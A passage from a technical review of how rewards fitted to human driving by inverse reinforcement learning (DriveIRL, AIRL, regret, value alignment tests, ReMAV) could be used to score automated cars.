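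Both planners use the scorer to choose their own car's trajectory, not to evaluate another car. The developers compared planners by counting collisions, takeovers and uncomfortable braking, and Tomov and colleagues warn that a single score can hide serious weaknesses. A tester could use the same network to score a trajectory from the car under test, but the network has only learned to rank candidates from its own generator. Phan-Minh and colleagues removed lane changes from their data, and TreeIRL plans only the car's speed along the lane centre, so neither scorer provides much basis for judging a motorway merge.

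Even within a lane, the car under test may end up somewhere the human drivers never did. To deal with this, DriveIRL randomly shifts the car's starting position during training, typically by about a metre. Without these shifts, the planner's tailgating rate rose from 1.5% to 5.5%. A network trained to score other cars would probably need much larger shifts, because the car under test may not stay close to human driving.

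### Missing inputs

A neural scorer can also have gaps that are hard to see from its output. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, tested a Motional planner of the same type around a cyclist. The car stopped safely each time, but a separate emergency system had stopped it. Later analysis showed that the scorer took no input about cyclists and had chosen trajectories that would have hit this one. If used to judge another car, that scorer would have given a near miss with a cyclist the same score as an empty road.

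Kenny and colleagues found the gap by replacing the network's last layer with a classifier for named situations, such as "close to cyclist", and calculating the reward from the classifier's output alone. The planner drove about as well as before. The probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1% throughout the tests, which made the safety driver more cautious. But across all situations, only 23% of the classifier's positive labels were correct, so the labels are more useful for finding possible problems than for explaining a particular score. A more direct check is to put a cyclist in the path of a recorded trajectory and see whether the trajectory's score falls.

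### Learning a reward by telling human driving from generated driving

DriveIRL and TreeIRL need a generator to supply the alternatives. Adversarial methods get them from a policy, a network that chooses the next action based on the current state. A second network, the discriminator, takes a state and an action and outputs the probability D that they came from a human recording. Training alternates between the two networks. The policy drives in simulation, and the discriminator learns to distinguish that driving from the human recordings. The policy then learns, through reinforcement learning, to produce driving that the discriminator classifies as human.

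Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a version that also yields a reward function, known as AIRL. It gives the discriminator a particular form:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and f is the network that training adjusts. Since D / (1 − D) = exp(f) / π, the reward for the policy is

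log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a|s)

The f term acts as the fitted reward. The second term favours actions that the policy rarely takes, which keeps it exploring.

AIRL can split f further. If s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor just below 1, then

f = g + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where g is the reward proper and the rest is the shaping term. The function Φ gives a value to each state, and the shaping term gives credit for moving to a state with a higher value. Over a whole drive, ignoring the discount, everything in between cancels and the shaping terms add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start). They therefore can't affect which of two routes between the same states is better.

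The split is useful because a reward learned from behaviour tends to depend on where the behaviour happened. *oIRL* (2020) describes such rewards as heavily entangled with the dynamics of their environment. If the left lane is always faster in the recordings, a single network may learn to reward being on the left, which is wrong in a scenario where the left lane is blocked. With the split, Φ can account for the advantage of being on the left, and g can represent the preference for speed. Fu and colleagues report that their rewards remained useful when the dynamics changed, though they tested this in simulated control tasks rather than driving. Φ can also have a meaning of its own, as in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which bases it on empowerment, a measure of how much influence an agent has over what happens next.

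For a tester, the score should come from g. A test clip usually ends while the car is still on the road, and two cars that started in the same state may end in different ones, so a score based on f would partly depend on each car's final state. The driving applications of AIRL discussed below use a single network without the split, and they use AIRL to train policies, mostly for simulated traffic. ReMAV, a method for testing automated cars, fits AIRL to the tested car's own driving instead of human driving.

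### A perfect policy leaves the discriminator with nothing to rank

For any given policy, the best possible discriminator outputs

D = p_human / (p_human + p_policy)

where each p is how often that state and action occur in the human or the generated driving. If a manoeuvre makes up 2% of the human driving and 0.1% of the policy's, D is 0.95. If the policy later overuses the manoeuvre and it reaches 4%, D falls to 0.33. The human driving hasn't changed, so the score depends on the policy that happened to be training at the time, which has nothing to do with the car under test.

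When the policy matches the human driving exactly, D is 0.5 everywhere and log D − log(1 − D) is zero for every action. Wang, Li and Chan (2021), in *Meta-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Decision-making Tasks*, trained policies to change lanes using simulated experts. Early in training, the discriminator gave high probabilities to the experts' driving and low ones to the policy's, but both then moved to about 0.5. This is a sign that the policy has learned to imitate the experts, but it also means that a tester can no longer use the discriminator to rank driving.

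The network f still ranks actions when D is 0.5, but by how common they are. In that case exp(f) equals π, so f is the logarithm of the probability that the policy, and therefore a human driver, takes a given action in a given state. Training does not constrain D or f in states that neither the drivers nor the policy reached, so a car under test that drives unusually could receive almost any score.

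### Rewards that depend on how long the drive lasts

Adversarial rewards are usually added up over an episode, which ends early if the car crashes or leaves the road. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) explains that a reward that is always positive therefore favours staying in the episode, and one that is always negative favours ending it.

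AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but the discriminator usually classifies the policy's driving correctly, so the policy's average reward is negative. Suppose passable driving receives −0.5 per step, or −25 over fifty steps. A car that swerves off the road and ends the episode after five steps, at −3 each, scores higher, with a total of −15. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in a policy trained to predict traffic, whose simulated cars left the track immediately to avoid further negative rewards.

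They fixed it by adding 5 to the reward at every step. In the example, the passable drive now totals 225 and the swerve totals 10. With this correction, 0.65% of their simulated vehicles collided within 10 seconds and 0.23% left the track, compared with 10.6% and 5.9% for a policy trained to copy human actions directly. The comparison shows that the corrected method works, but it doesn't isolate the effect of adding 5.

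The offset can also give the worse car a higher total. Suppose another car drives better, with a reward of −0.2 per step, and finishes the same route in 40 steps. With the offset, its total is 192, less than the 225 of the slower, worse car. Adding a constant to each step's reward preserves the ranking only between drives of the same length.

A fixed offset has a further problem, which the same group addressed later that year. A stronger discriminator gives the policy lower rewards, so adding 5 may make the average reward positive with one discriminator and leave it negative with another. Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, therefore recalculate the offset in every round of training:

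offset = target average − current average

They tested this on an existing traffic model with two datasets. The collision rate fell from 1.09% with the fixed offset of 5 to 0.67% on one dataset, and from 1.38% to 0.70% on the other. The average error in final position barely changed on the first, from 7.86 to 7.79 metres, and rose from 8.51 to 9.05 metres on the second. The target still has to be tuned by hand. For their own model, they chose 9 for one dataset and 33 for the other. When they set it too high, the cars became safer but less like the recorded drivers.

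Another remedy drops the assumption that the reward is zero after an episode ends. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) adds a state for the end of the episode and learns a reward for it. But *Addressing reward bias* points out that this method has trouble with tasks that can end in several ways, as a drive can end at its destination or in a crash. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) warns that heavy penalties in such tasks can teach an agent to end the episode without finishing the task.

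A simpler option is to score every car over the same length of time and penalise crashes separately. Averaging the reward over the steps driven is not enough, because a car that drives well for nine seconds and crashes in the tenth would still have a good average.

### Resemblance is not quality

*Learning Accurate, Comfortable and Human-like Driving* (Hecker, Dai and Van Gool, 2019) is an early attempt to make a car drive like a person. A network predicts steering and speed from a camera and maps, and a discriminator learns to tell half-second stretches of the network's output from human driving. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool use the discriminator only to train the network, and calculate their "human-likeness score" separately. They sort human manoeuvres into 75 clusters and count how often the network's manoeuvre falls in the same cluster as the human's at that moment.

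The full system scored 29.3%, compared with 27.8% for the same system without the discriminator. It is hard to say whether 29% is low without a second human driver's score on the same roads. The test is also open loop, so it has the same weakness as displacement error. Hecker and colleagues want cars to resemble human drivers because other people will then find them easier to predict, but they don't claim that human driving is superior.

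A discriminator's output has a similar limitation when used as a score, because it measures how easily the network can distinguish a piece of driving from the recordings by any difference between them. Konstantinidis and colleagues had to add random noise to the recorded human actions in their work on predicting traffic, because the discriminator could otherwise easily identify the policy's more variable actions. Similarly, a car under test could score worse for driving more smoothly than the recorded tracks.

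Konstantinidis and colleagues also say that a model of human traffic has to reproduce tailgating and reckless driving, while an automated car should drive safely and conservatively. If most recorded drivers keep a gap of about one second, a discriminator may give a lower score to a car that always keeps three. A weighted sum with a penalty on closeness would score that car higher for its longer gap, even if no recorded driver ever left one that long. The penalty's weight can still be wrong, but the engineer can see that the penalty favours longer gaps.

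The Motional results show that a planner can closely resemble human drivers without driving well. In simulation, DriveIRL without its filter stayed closer to the human drivers' paths than any other planner in the table, but on the road it needed safety takeovers more often than any of them.

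## Turning a fitted reward into a test score

A fitted reward function gives a number to any trajectory whose features a tester can measure. To turn that number into a test result, the tester has to decide what to compare it with and how to combine results from many scenarios, and either decision can change which car ranks highest.

### The published record is thin

In software testing, an oracle is a program that judges whether other software behaved correctly. *A Language for Autonomous Vehicles Testing Oracles* (Evans, Soffa and Elbaum, 2020) defines a scoring oracle as one that calculates a number from a record of the car's behaviour and surroundings, so that testers can rank cars. CARLA's driving score meets this definition, and so would a reward fitted to human driving.

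No fully documented study seems to have fitted a reward to human drivers, on the road or in a simulator, and then used it to score a separate automated car. Companies may have done this privately, since Evans and colleagues note that most commercial oracles are not broadly available.

Two published studies come close to scoring automated cars this way. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, devised a short test of whether a machine's reward function agrees with a person's, and tried it in a driving simulation. But they learned the person's reward from answers to questions instead of from driving, and the machines they tested were lists of reward weights with no driving software. Sharif and Marijan (2023), in *ReMAV*, used IRL to test a simulated car, but they fitted the reward to that car's own driving. As far as they knew, nobody had previously used IRL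 this way to test automated cars.

Other work covers part of the problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Learning* (Ozkan, Rocque and Ma, 2021) fitted cost functions to people in a driving simulator, but only to model those people. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) evaluates an automated car's trajectories by how well they match the reasons of the people involved, and does not use a fitted reward. In its example, a car is stuck behind a slow cyclist where double yellow lines forbid overtaking. The car obeys the lines, and after a few seconds the human driver takes over and passes the cyclist. A fitted reward could handle this case if its features included delay and crossing the line, because the weights would show how much delay drivers accept before they cross.

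The argument for the scores below therefore relies mostly on the mathematics of the maximum-entropy model, along with ideas from planning and detecting failures in robots.

### Four possible scores

Let R be the fitted reward and ξ the trajectory that the car under test drove in some scenario. A tester could report any of these numbers:

raw reward = R(ξ)

regret = R(best available trajectory) − R(ξ)

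difference from the average human = R(ξ) − average R of people in the same scenario

rank = share of people in the same scenario whose R is no higher than R(ξ)

Higher is better for all of them except regret, where zero is best.

The three-candidate example shows how they differ. After one step of fitting, its weights were 0.67 for speed deficit and 1.0 for closeness. That situation is scenario 1, in which the car under test drives B, keeping up its speed by staying right behind the car ahead. Scenario 2 is heavy traffic with only two options, D and E. D has a speed deficit of 0.9 and a closeness of 1.2, while E has a speed deficit of 1.2 and a closeness of 1.1. The car drives E. (Values above 1 mean that the situation is more extreme than anything in the recordings that set the scale.) Both scenarios use the fitted model's own probabilities in place of the human drivers.

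| Score | Scenario 1, car drives B | Scenario 2, car drives E | Worse drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | −0.80 | −1.90 | scenario 2 |
| Regret | 0.80 − 0.43 = 0.37 | 1.90 − 1.80 = 0.10 | scenario 1 |
| Difference from the average human | −0.25 | −0.05 | scenario 1 |
| Rank | 26% | 47% | scenario 1 |

The car received a much lower raw reward in scenario 2, but it drove worse in scenario 1 by every other measure. It tailgated in scenario 1 although it had two better options. In scenario 2 both options were poor, and the one it chose was nearly as good as the other.

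Under the maximum-entropy model, regret also measures how much more often people would choose the best trajectory than the car's. A regret of 0.37 means about 1.4 times as often, and a regret of 0.10 means about 1.1 times as often.

These figures depend on the weights. With the weights fitted to the ten pooled drives, about (4.8, 4.1), the regrets are about 1.1 in scenario 1 and 1.0 in scenario 2, so the two drives are almost equally bad. The raw rewards are about −3.3 and −10.3, further apart than before. Regret therefore accounts for the difference between scenarios, but a tester still needs well-fitted weights to use it.

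### Why raw reward does not carry over between scenarios

Suppose that every candidate in one scenario receives the same extra reward c. The probability of each candidate becomes

exp(R(ξ) + c) / Σ exp(R(ξ′) + c) = exp(c) exp(R(ξ)) / (exp(c) Z) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z

The factor exp(c) cancels, so the model gives every human choice the same probability as before. We therefore can't determine c from recorded driving, however much we collect, and c can be different in every scenario. If both options in scenario 2 receive an extra 2, D scores 0.20 and E scores 0.10. The model still predicts that about 53% of people choose D, and the car's regret is still 0.10. But judged by raw reward, the car now seems to have driven better in scenario 2 than in scenario 1.

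The same thing happens during fitting. Suppose an engineer adds a feature for rain, which has the same value for every candidate in a scenario. The feature's expected value always equals its demonstrated value, so the gradient for its weight is zero. The weight therefore doesn't measure how drivers feel about rain, because it stays at its initial value unless a regularisation penalty pulls it to zero.

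A weighted sum of ordinary features does not avoid the problem, even though no constant is left to choose once the weights are known. Both options in scenario 2 have a speed deficit of at least 0.9 and a closeness of at least 1.1. These minimums come from the traffic and account for −1.70 of E's −1.90, so the driver could affect only the rest. To treat the −1.70 as meaningful, a tester has to assume that the trade-offs people make within a scenario can also be used to measure how much better one scenario is than another, although people never got to choose between scenarios.

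Raw reward is still enough for the common task of comparing two cars that drive the same scenarios from the same starting states. The constants cancel when the tester subtracts one car's average reward from the other's, so the result equals the difference in average regret with the sign reversed. The tester needs regret, or a comparison with people, to find a car's worst scenarios or to compare cars that drove different scenarios.

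### What counts as the best available trajectory

Regret depends on what the tester thinks the car could have done. *From Proxy Learning to Driving Decisions* (2026), which proposes a way of evaluating planners, splits it into two parts:

total regret = support regret + selection regret

Support regret is the gap between the best trajectory in a wider comparison set and the best one among the planner's own candidates. Selection regret is the gap between the planner's best candidate and the one it picked. If the planner in scenario 1 had considered only B and C, its regret of 0.37 would consist of 0.07 in support regret for never generating A and 0.30 in selection regret for picking B over C. Better scoring of the candidates could eliminate the selection regret, but the support regret would remain unless the planner generated better candidates.

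The wider set of candidates has to come from the tester and be the same for every car. If a tester compared each car only with the candidates that car generated, a planner that generated only bad plans would have zero regret as long as it picked the least bad one. The set should also include the trajectory each tested car drove, since a car that drove better than all the tester's candidates would otherwise have negative regret. Adding candidates can raise regret but never lower it, so regrets from different samplers are not comparable.

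Regret measured in hindsight can penalize a car for missing something it couldn't have known. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (2024) uses regret to find the prediction errors that spoil a robot's decisions, and compares each decision with the best one in hindsight. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. The best trajectory in hindsight slows down before the pedestrian comes into view, so even a flawless driver has some regret. This is useful for finding prediction errors, since the robot failed to predict something that mattered, but it seems unfair for judging a car. Comparing the car with people who drove the same scenario mostly removes the unfairness, because they couldn't see behind the van either.

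In closed loop, a tester can calculate regret for the whole run or for each plan. Whole-run regret needs an estimate of the best run from the same start, including how the traffic would have responded. Plan-by-plan regret is easier to calculate, but it can stay low after a mistake. Once the car in the motorway merge has pulled in front of faster traffic, its remaining options are all poor, and it may well pick the best of them every time. The tester then has to catch the mistake in the plan that contained the merge, and can do so only if that plan is long enough to include the other driver's braking.

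### Putting regrets on one scale

Subtracting the best reward removes the unknown constant, but the same regret may still mean different things in different scenarios. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* describes two scenarios with regrets of 11.4 and 11.7, which look equally bad. To fix this, it converts rewards into probabilities, using the same exponential rule as maximum-entropy IRL, and calculates regret from those. The first scenario then scores 0.56 and the second 0.34. The rewards came from the robot's own planner, so the example shows the scaling problem but doesn't show that people would agree with the new order.

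A simple test score subtracts the probability of the car's trajectory from that of the best one, using a reward fitted to human drivers. This gives 0.12 in scenario 1 and 0.05 in scenario 2. But the score depends heavily on the number of candidate trajectories. If the sampler produced ten copies of each trajectory in scenario 1, every probability would fall to a tenth and the score would shrink to 0.012, while ordinary regret would stay at 0.37. Probabilities also can't go below zero, so a near miss and a fatal crash can get practically the same score.

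Another option is to divide regret by something. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that multiplying a reward function by 10 multiplies regret by 10 without changing which behaviour is best. Dividing regret by the best attainable value fixes that, but the result then changes if someone adds a constant to the reward, which brings back the problem with raw reward. The thesis instead proposes proportional regret, the share of the attainable value that was lost, and proves that neither change affects it. For a single choice among candidates, this amounts to

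proportional regret = (best reward − driven reward) / (best reward − worst reward)

Proportional regret is 1 in both scenarios of the example because the car took the worst option each time, so it doesn't reflect how little the options differed in reward in scenario 2. It is also very sensitive to the worst option. If the sampler adds a crash with a reward of −10 to scenario 1, the proportional regret of driving B falls from 1 to about 0.04.

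Ordinary regret is probably the best default for rewards fitted with the maximum-entropy model. How consistently people choose in the human data determines the overall size of the weights, so a tester doesn't have to set it. But this assumes that people are equally consistent everywhere. If drivers choose more haphazardly at busy junctions than on empty motorways, one set of weights will overstate regrets at junctions and understate them on motorways. Wang and colleagues also suggest that drivers' preferences may vary with the situation, and propose future work on rewards that adapt to it.

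### Comparing the car with people

Comparing a car with the average human requires several people's drives from the same starting state. A driving simulator can supply these, but with road recordings the tester has to use the fitted model to estimate what other people would have done, as in the table. The model's errors, which can be large, then affect the score. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) checked an IRL driver model against real driving and found that it predicted the right tactical behaviour (roughly, the right manoeuvre) only 40% of the time.

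The comparison also has a statistical benefit. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) trains a planner against hostile simulated traffic and compares its result in each scene with that of a fixed reference planner. If J is the planner's score and J_ref the reference's, the variance of the difference across scenes is

Var(J_ref − J) = Var(J) + Var(J_ref) − 2 Cov(J, J_ref)

Hard scenes lower both the car's score and the reference's score, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the variation. Suppose both scores have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The difference has a variance of 0.4, so a tester needs only 40% as many scenarios to measure its average as precisely as the average of the car's score alone. With a correlation below 0.5, the difference is noisier than the car's score. The same arithmetic applies if the reference is a group of human drivers, although the paper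 used the comparison for training and did not test it that way.

Rank is the easiest score to explain to someone who knows nothing about reward functions, because it can be stated as "the car drove at least as well as 47% of people." It uses only the order of the rewards, so it needs no common scale across scenarios. But it doesn't measure how bad the worst drives were. A car that does slightly worse than all 40 participants and a car that drives into a wall both rank at zero.

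A car can also rank high without driving like a human. Under a reward that penalises closeness, for example, a car that always keeps a three-second gap could rank above every human and still do badly on a measure of human-likeness. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse asks how to measure a driving policy's resemblance to people with a single number, and examines the Waymo Open Sim Agent Challenge, a benchmark for how realistic simulated road users are.

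The car's score depends on whose driving sets the standard. Wang and colleagues recommend separate reward functions for different driving styles, which would give the car separate ranks among cautious and normal drivers. Ozkan and colleagues found that fitting a distribution of cost functions to each driver reproduced the driver's behaviour better than fitting a single function. A tester could score the car with many functions from such a distribution and report the range of scores. Safety assessments often use a stricter human standard, a model of a reference driver. According to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), the model should represent a careful and competent driver, and the car should avoid every collision that such a driver could avoid. That standard gives a clear pass or fail, but it does not cover an inconsiderate merge that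 ends without a crash.

### From many scenarios to one result

When a tester runs a car through many scenarios, it is safer to count crashes separately and use the fitted reward to compare the drives without one. If the tester averages regret over all the drives and crashes contribute much to that average, the result depends on a collision weight set by hand. Suppose that in a thousand scenarios, car X has a regret of 0.15 every time, while car Y drives perfectly in 990 and crashes in the other ten. With the collision weight of 10 that Huang, Wu and Lv chose, each crash adds about 10 to car Y's total regret, so its average is about 0.10 and it beats car X. With a weight of 20, car Y's average would be about 0.20 and it would lose.

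The opposite approach is to report only the worst result. This catches car Y, but the worst of a thousand results may reflect one strange scenario or a simulator fault more than the car's driving, and it tends to get worse as the tester adds scenarios. A compromise is to average the worst 1% of results, which gives 0.15 for car X and about 10 for car Y. Publishing this figure alongside the overall average would require no extra testing and would show whether a car's regret comes from a steady habit or from rare disasters.

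An average also depends on how much each scenario counts. In the two-scenario example, suppose car P drives B and D, with regrets of 0.37 and 0, and car Q drives A and E, with regrets of 0 and 0.10. With equal weights, car Q has the lower average regret, 0.05 against 0.19. If scenario 2 counts four times as much as scenario 1, car P has the lower average, 0.07 against 0.08. The right weights depend on what the tester wants to know. Weighting scenarios by how often they happen on the road estimates how the car would do in ordinary use, but a tester interested in difficult cut-ins will run far more of them than any driver meets. The tester should fix the weights before seeing the results.

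### A driver's test with few questions

Brown and colleagues took the worst-case approach to its limit. Let V*(s) be the total reward that the best possible driver would collect from state s onwards, with later rewards counting for less, and let V(s) be the total that the tested machine would collect. Both totals use the person's reward function. The machine is ε-value aligned if

V*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε for every state s

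The left side is the machine's regret from that state. The machine fails if its regret from any single state exceeds ε, however well it does on average. If ε is zero, it has to act optimally everywhere.

Testing a car in every possible state isn't feasible, so they looked for what they call a "driver's test", a small set of questions that would work for any machine. They distinguish this from a regret score, which measures how much reward a machine would collect. The test only has to establish whether the machine passes, so it can be much shorter.

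Their main theorem covers machines that always act optimally under a reward function that is a weighted sum of the same features as the person's. A short test can verify that such a machine is exactly aligned if it can report its reward weights, its rewards in particular states, its estimates of future reward, or its preferences between trajectories.

The proof turns each of the person's preferences into an inequality on the machine's weights. In scenario 1, a person with weights (0.67, 1.0) likes A best. A machine with different weights will also drive A if its closeness weight is between 0.4 and 2 times its speed weight, which are the limits from the fitting example. Asking "A or B?" checks the lower limit and asking "A or C?" checks the upper one, so two questions are enough to determine whether the machine will drive A in scenario 1.

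Scenario 2 needs no question, because a machine prefers D to E if its closeness weight is less than three times its speed weight, and any machine that passed the first two questions already satisfies that inequality. The general method is to write such an inequality for every state and every pair of a best action and a worse one, using the features that the machine can expect to accumulate after each action. Linear programming then removes the redundant inequalities. In one small grid world, two questions about preferences were enough to check any machine that met the conditions.

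The inequalities have to be strict because a machine with all its weights at zero gives every action the same reward. Every action is then optimal by its own reward, including good driving, so a test that only checked for consistency with good driving would pass it.

### How far real cars meet the conditions

The car in the two-scenario example shows how hard the second condition is to meet. It acted as if closeness mattered less than 0.4 times as much as speed when it chose B over A, but more than three times as much when it chose E over D. The only weights that make both choices optimal are negative, which would mean a reward for driving slowly and tailgating. More plausibly, the car doesn't consistently maximise any reward of this form. Many automated cars probably don't either, and for them, good choices in a few situations don't guarantee good choices in others.

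Most driving software also can't rank two trajectories supplied by a tester, so the tester can only observe how the car drives. A planner with a learned scorer, such as DriveIRL, could in principle rank them.

Brown and colleagues prove that watching a machine can never fully verify it if its actions may vary at random. Suppose a car has a 1% chance of running any red light. It will pass a test with fifty red lights about 60% of the time, and no finite number of lights can rule out the fault. If the car always does the same thing in the same state, this problem disappears, but the tester would still have to check every state.

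They therefore tried three shortcuts for choosing which states to check, using small grid worlds and machines with randomly generated rewards. The first checks critical states, where the best action is much better than the average one. It produced many redundant questions and needed careful tuning. The second checks states along trajectories that would be especially useful for teaching someone the reward. It was almost perfectly accurate and used fewer questions. The third checks only the states behind the non-redundant inequalities. It used even fewer questions but let more bad machines pass. All three require the tester to calculate the best action in each state, which is easy in a grid world but hard in traffic.

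Another theorem shows that two tests can establish approximate alignment across infinitely many environments that share the same states and reward. But the tester must be able to design both environments freely and find out everything the machine would do in each, so the result has little practical use for testing cars.

### The driving experiment

For driving, Brown and colleagues used a simple simulation with one other car. A person, or a program standing in for one, repeatedly chose the better of two trajectories. The researchers used up to 100 of these answers to estimate the person's reward and build a test. They dropped duplicate and redundant questions, and any where the two trajectories had nearly equal rewards. A machine passed if its answers to all the remaining questions matched the person's.

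With simulated people, the best tests classified every machine correctly, and one needed only six of the original 100 questions. Collecting more than 50 answers from the simulated person helped little. But the "machines" were randomly generated sets of reward weights, and a machine counted as truly aligned if it agreed with the simulated person on a larger pool of more than 1,000 questions of the same kind. The experiment therefore shows that a short questionnaire can predict the answers to a long one, but it did not check whether the machines that passed drove well.

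In a pilot study, the researchers supplied real human preferences themselves, and accuracy peaked at 72%. Guessing would have been right about half the time, because they had aimed for a roughly equal mix of aligned and misaligned machines. To decide which machines were truly aligned, they generated one optimal trajectory for each and judged whether it looked reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified" because a machine can drive reasonably in one place and badly in states that a reasonable driver seldom reaches.

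A machine can fail a question that compares two bad trajectories even if it would never choose either. In the experiment, adding randomly generated questions made the test so strict that almost nothing passed. Regret avoids this problem because it compares what the car did with the best option and does not depend on how the car would rank the options it rejected.

### ReMAV and the car's own habits

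Sharif and Marijan applied IRL to a working car in simulation, but with a different aim. The car they tested was a neural network that they had trained by reinforcement learning to drive from camera images in CARLA. They recorded 50 episodes of its driving in each of three scenarios: a straight road, a pedestrian crossing and a three-way junction with other cars. They then used AIRL, the adversarial method, to fit a reward to these recordings instead of the usual recordings of human drivers.

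Next, they let the car drive again, recorded its reward at each step, and set a threshold for each scenario:

threshold = mean reward − 2 × standard deviation

Raw rewards aren't comparable across scenarios, so each scenario had its own threshold: −12.05 for the straight road, −3.85 for the crossing and −10.92 for the junction. A reward of −8 would trigger an attack at the crossing but not on the straight road.

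During testing, whenever the reward fell below the threshold, they added a little random noise to the next camera image or to the movements of the other road users. They reasoned that the car's decisions are least certain in these states, so a small disturbance should be enough to make the car fail. They compared this with adding noise at random steps and at every step.

| Method | States with added noise | Failures found |
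|---|---|---|
| ReMAV | 9.8% | 34.3% |
| Noise at random steps | 49.8% | 11% |
| Noise at every step | 100% | 11.2% |

At the pedestrian crossing, the rate of collisions with pedestrians rose from 0.8% in normal driving to 33% with noise in the images and 49% with noise in the pedestrians' movements. At the junction, ReMAV found the first collision after an average of 47 seconds of driving, compared with 45 minutes for random noise and 25 minutes for constant noise. On the straight road, ReMAV added the most noise but caused no collisions, and the car only occasionally left the road.

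The low failure rate with constant noise is puzzling, because adding noise at every step includes all the steps that ReMAV would have picked. It should cause at least as many failures unless the extra noise somehow keeps the car away from situations it handles badly. The off-road rates suggest that results varied a lot between runs. At the crossing, the car's off-road rate was 21% in normal driving and 0% with constant noise in the pedestrians' movements, and the noise is unlikely to have improved its steering. ReMAV's advantage may be real, but three scenarios and one car are not enough to be sure how large it is. Sharif and Marijan also report that ReMAV took fewer simulation steps to reach the first pedestrian collision than an earlier stress-testing method, 925 compared with 4,060, but they warn that the two methods can't be compared on equal terms.

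Even if the advantage holds up, a low ReMAV reward means only that the discriminator scores the car's action as unlike its usual behaviour, not that the car is driving badly. If a car always tailgates, the reward learned from its driving would be high for tailgating, and if the car once left a proper gap, ReMAV might attack at that moment. A reward fitted to people who keep proper gaps would instead be low for tailgating and high for leaving a proper gap.

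A tester could use a reward fitted to the car's own driving to find scenarios where the car is likely to go wrong, then use regret under a reward fitted to human driving to judge how badly it drove in them. Those regrets would show how bad the car's failures are. Because the search targets the car's weak spots, the tester would need a separate, representative set of scenarios to estimate how it usually drives.

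## Does the fitted reward describe what drivers want?

Every score from a fitted reward relies on the assumption that the weights describe what the drivers were trying to do. This assumption is hard to test because nobody can look up a driver's true weights. Theory shows how much anyone could learn from recorded driving, and experiments show how well fitted rewards predict driving that wasn't used to fit them. A tester can also score a few drives whose correct ranking is obvious and check whether the reward ranks them that way.

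### Many rewards explain the same driving

Potential-based shaping adds the same term as AIRL, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), to a reward R, and Φ can be any function of the state. Over a drive of T steps most of these terms cancel, so the total under the new reward R′ is

Σ γᵗ R′ = Σ γᵗ R + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

On a long drive, γᵀ shrinks towards zero, leaving only −Φ(s₀). This term is the same however the person drives, so the same driving is best under both R and R′. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999.

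Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that even perfect data would leave this ambiguity. Suppose we knew π(a|s), the exact probability that a driver takes each action in each state. Under the maximum-entropy model, the reward satisfies

R(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

where V(s) is how good it is for the driver to be in state s, counting everything that follows, and E is the average over possible next states. We can't observe V, and whatever V we choose, the formula gives a reward that reproduces the driving exactly. If V is zero everywhere, the formula says that drivers simply like doing whatever they usually do.

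Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much different kinds of data leave undetermined about a reward. Data that show only a driver's best action in each state fit many more rewards than data that show how often the driver takes each action. They also point out that the remaining ambiguity matters only if it affects the reward's intended use. Shaping is harmless for planning in the same environment because all the shaped rewards have the same best policy there. If the environment responds differently to the car's actions, those rewards may have different best policies.

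Shaping doesn't affect the regret of a long run, because it changes the best drive's total and the car's total by the same −Φ(s₀). But a five-second clip keeps the Φ(s_T) term, and drivers act partly for the sake of what happens after the clip ends. A driver who closes up on a slow lorry before overtaking it accepts closeness now in return for speed later. If the clip ends before the driver overtakes, it shows only the closeness, so the fitted reward penalises closeness only lightly.

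### Preferences and mistakes

Shaping is a problem even if drivers choose well by their own standards. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue that if drivers also make mistakes, we can't tell their mistakes from their preferences by their behaviour alone. The paper treats behaviour as the result of a reward and a procedure that turns the reward into actions. The same driving could come from someone who maximises a reward R, someone with the opposite reward who always picks the worst action, or someone with no preferences who follows a fixed habit. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the absurd explanations are about as simple as any other and may be simpler than the true one.

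Maximum-entropy IRL deals with this by assuming that people's mistakes are random and that mistakes are rarer the more reward they lose. Systematic mistakes don't fit this assumption. Suppose drivers dislike closeness, measured as exp(−h) for a headway of h seconds, with a weight of 5, but they overestimate every headway by half a second. They then respond to exp(−(h + 0.5)), which is about 0.61 × exp(−h), so they make the same choices as drivers who judge headways correctly and have a weight of about 3. The fit gives this lower weight and predicts the choices perfectly, so collecting more recordings won't reveal the mistake. A tested car that tailgates then loses only about 60% of the points it would lose under the drivers' own preferences.

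We might still be able to infer what drivers want by using a separate experiment to measure how people misjudge headways and building that misjudgement into the model. We can't get this information from the recordings alone.

### Narrowing the range of rewards

The simplest way to reduce the ambiguity is to restrict the reward to a weighted sum of a few features, which can't represent every function Φ. For example, if no feature depends on the lane, the fit can't assign a separate value to the left lane. With this restriction and enough varied data, only one set of weights fits best.

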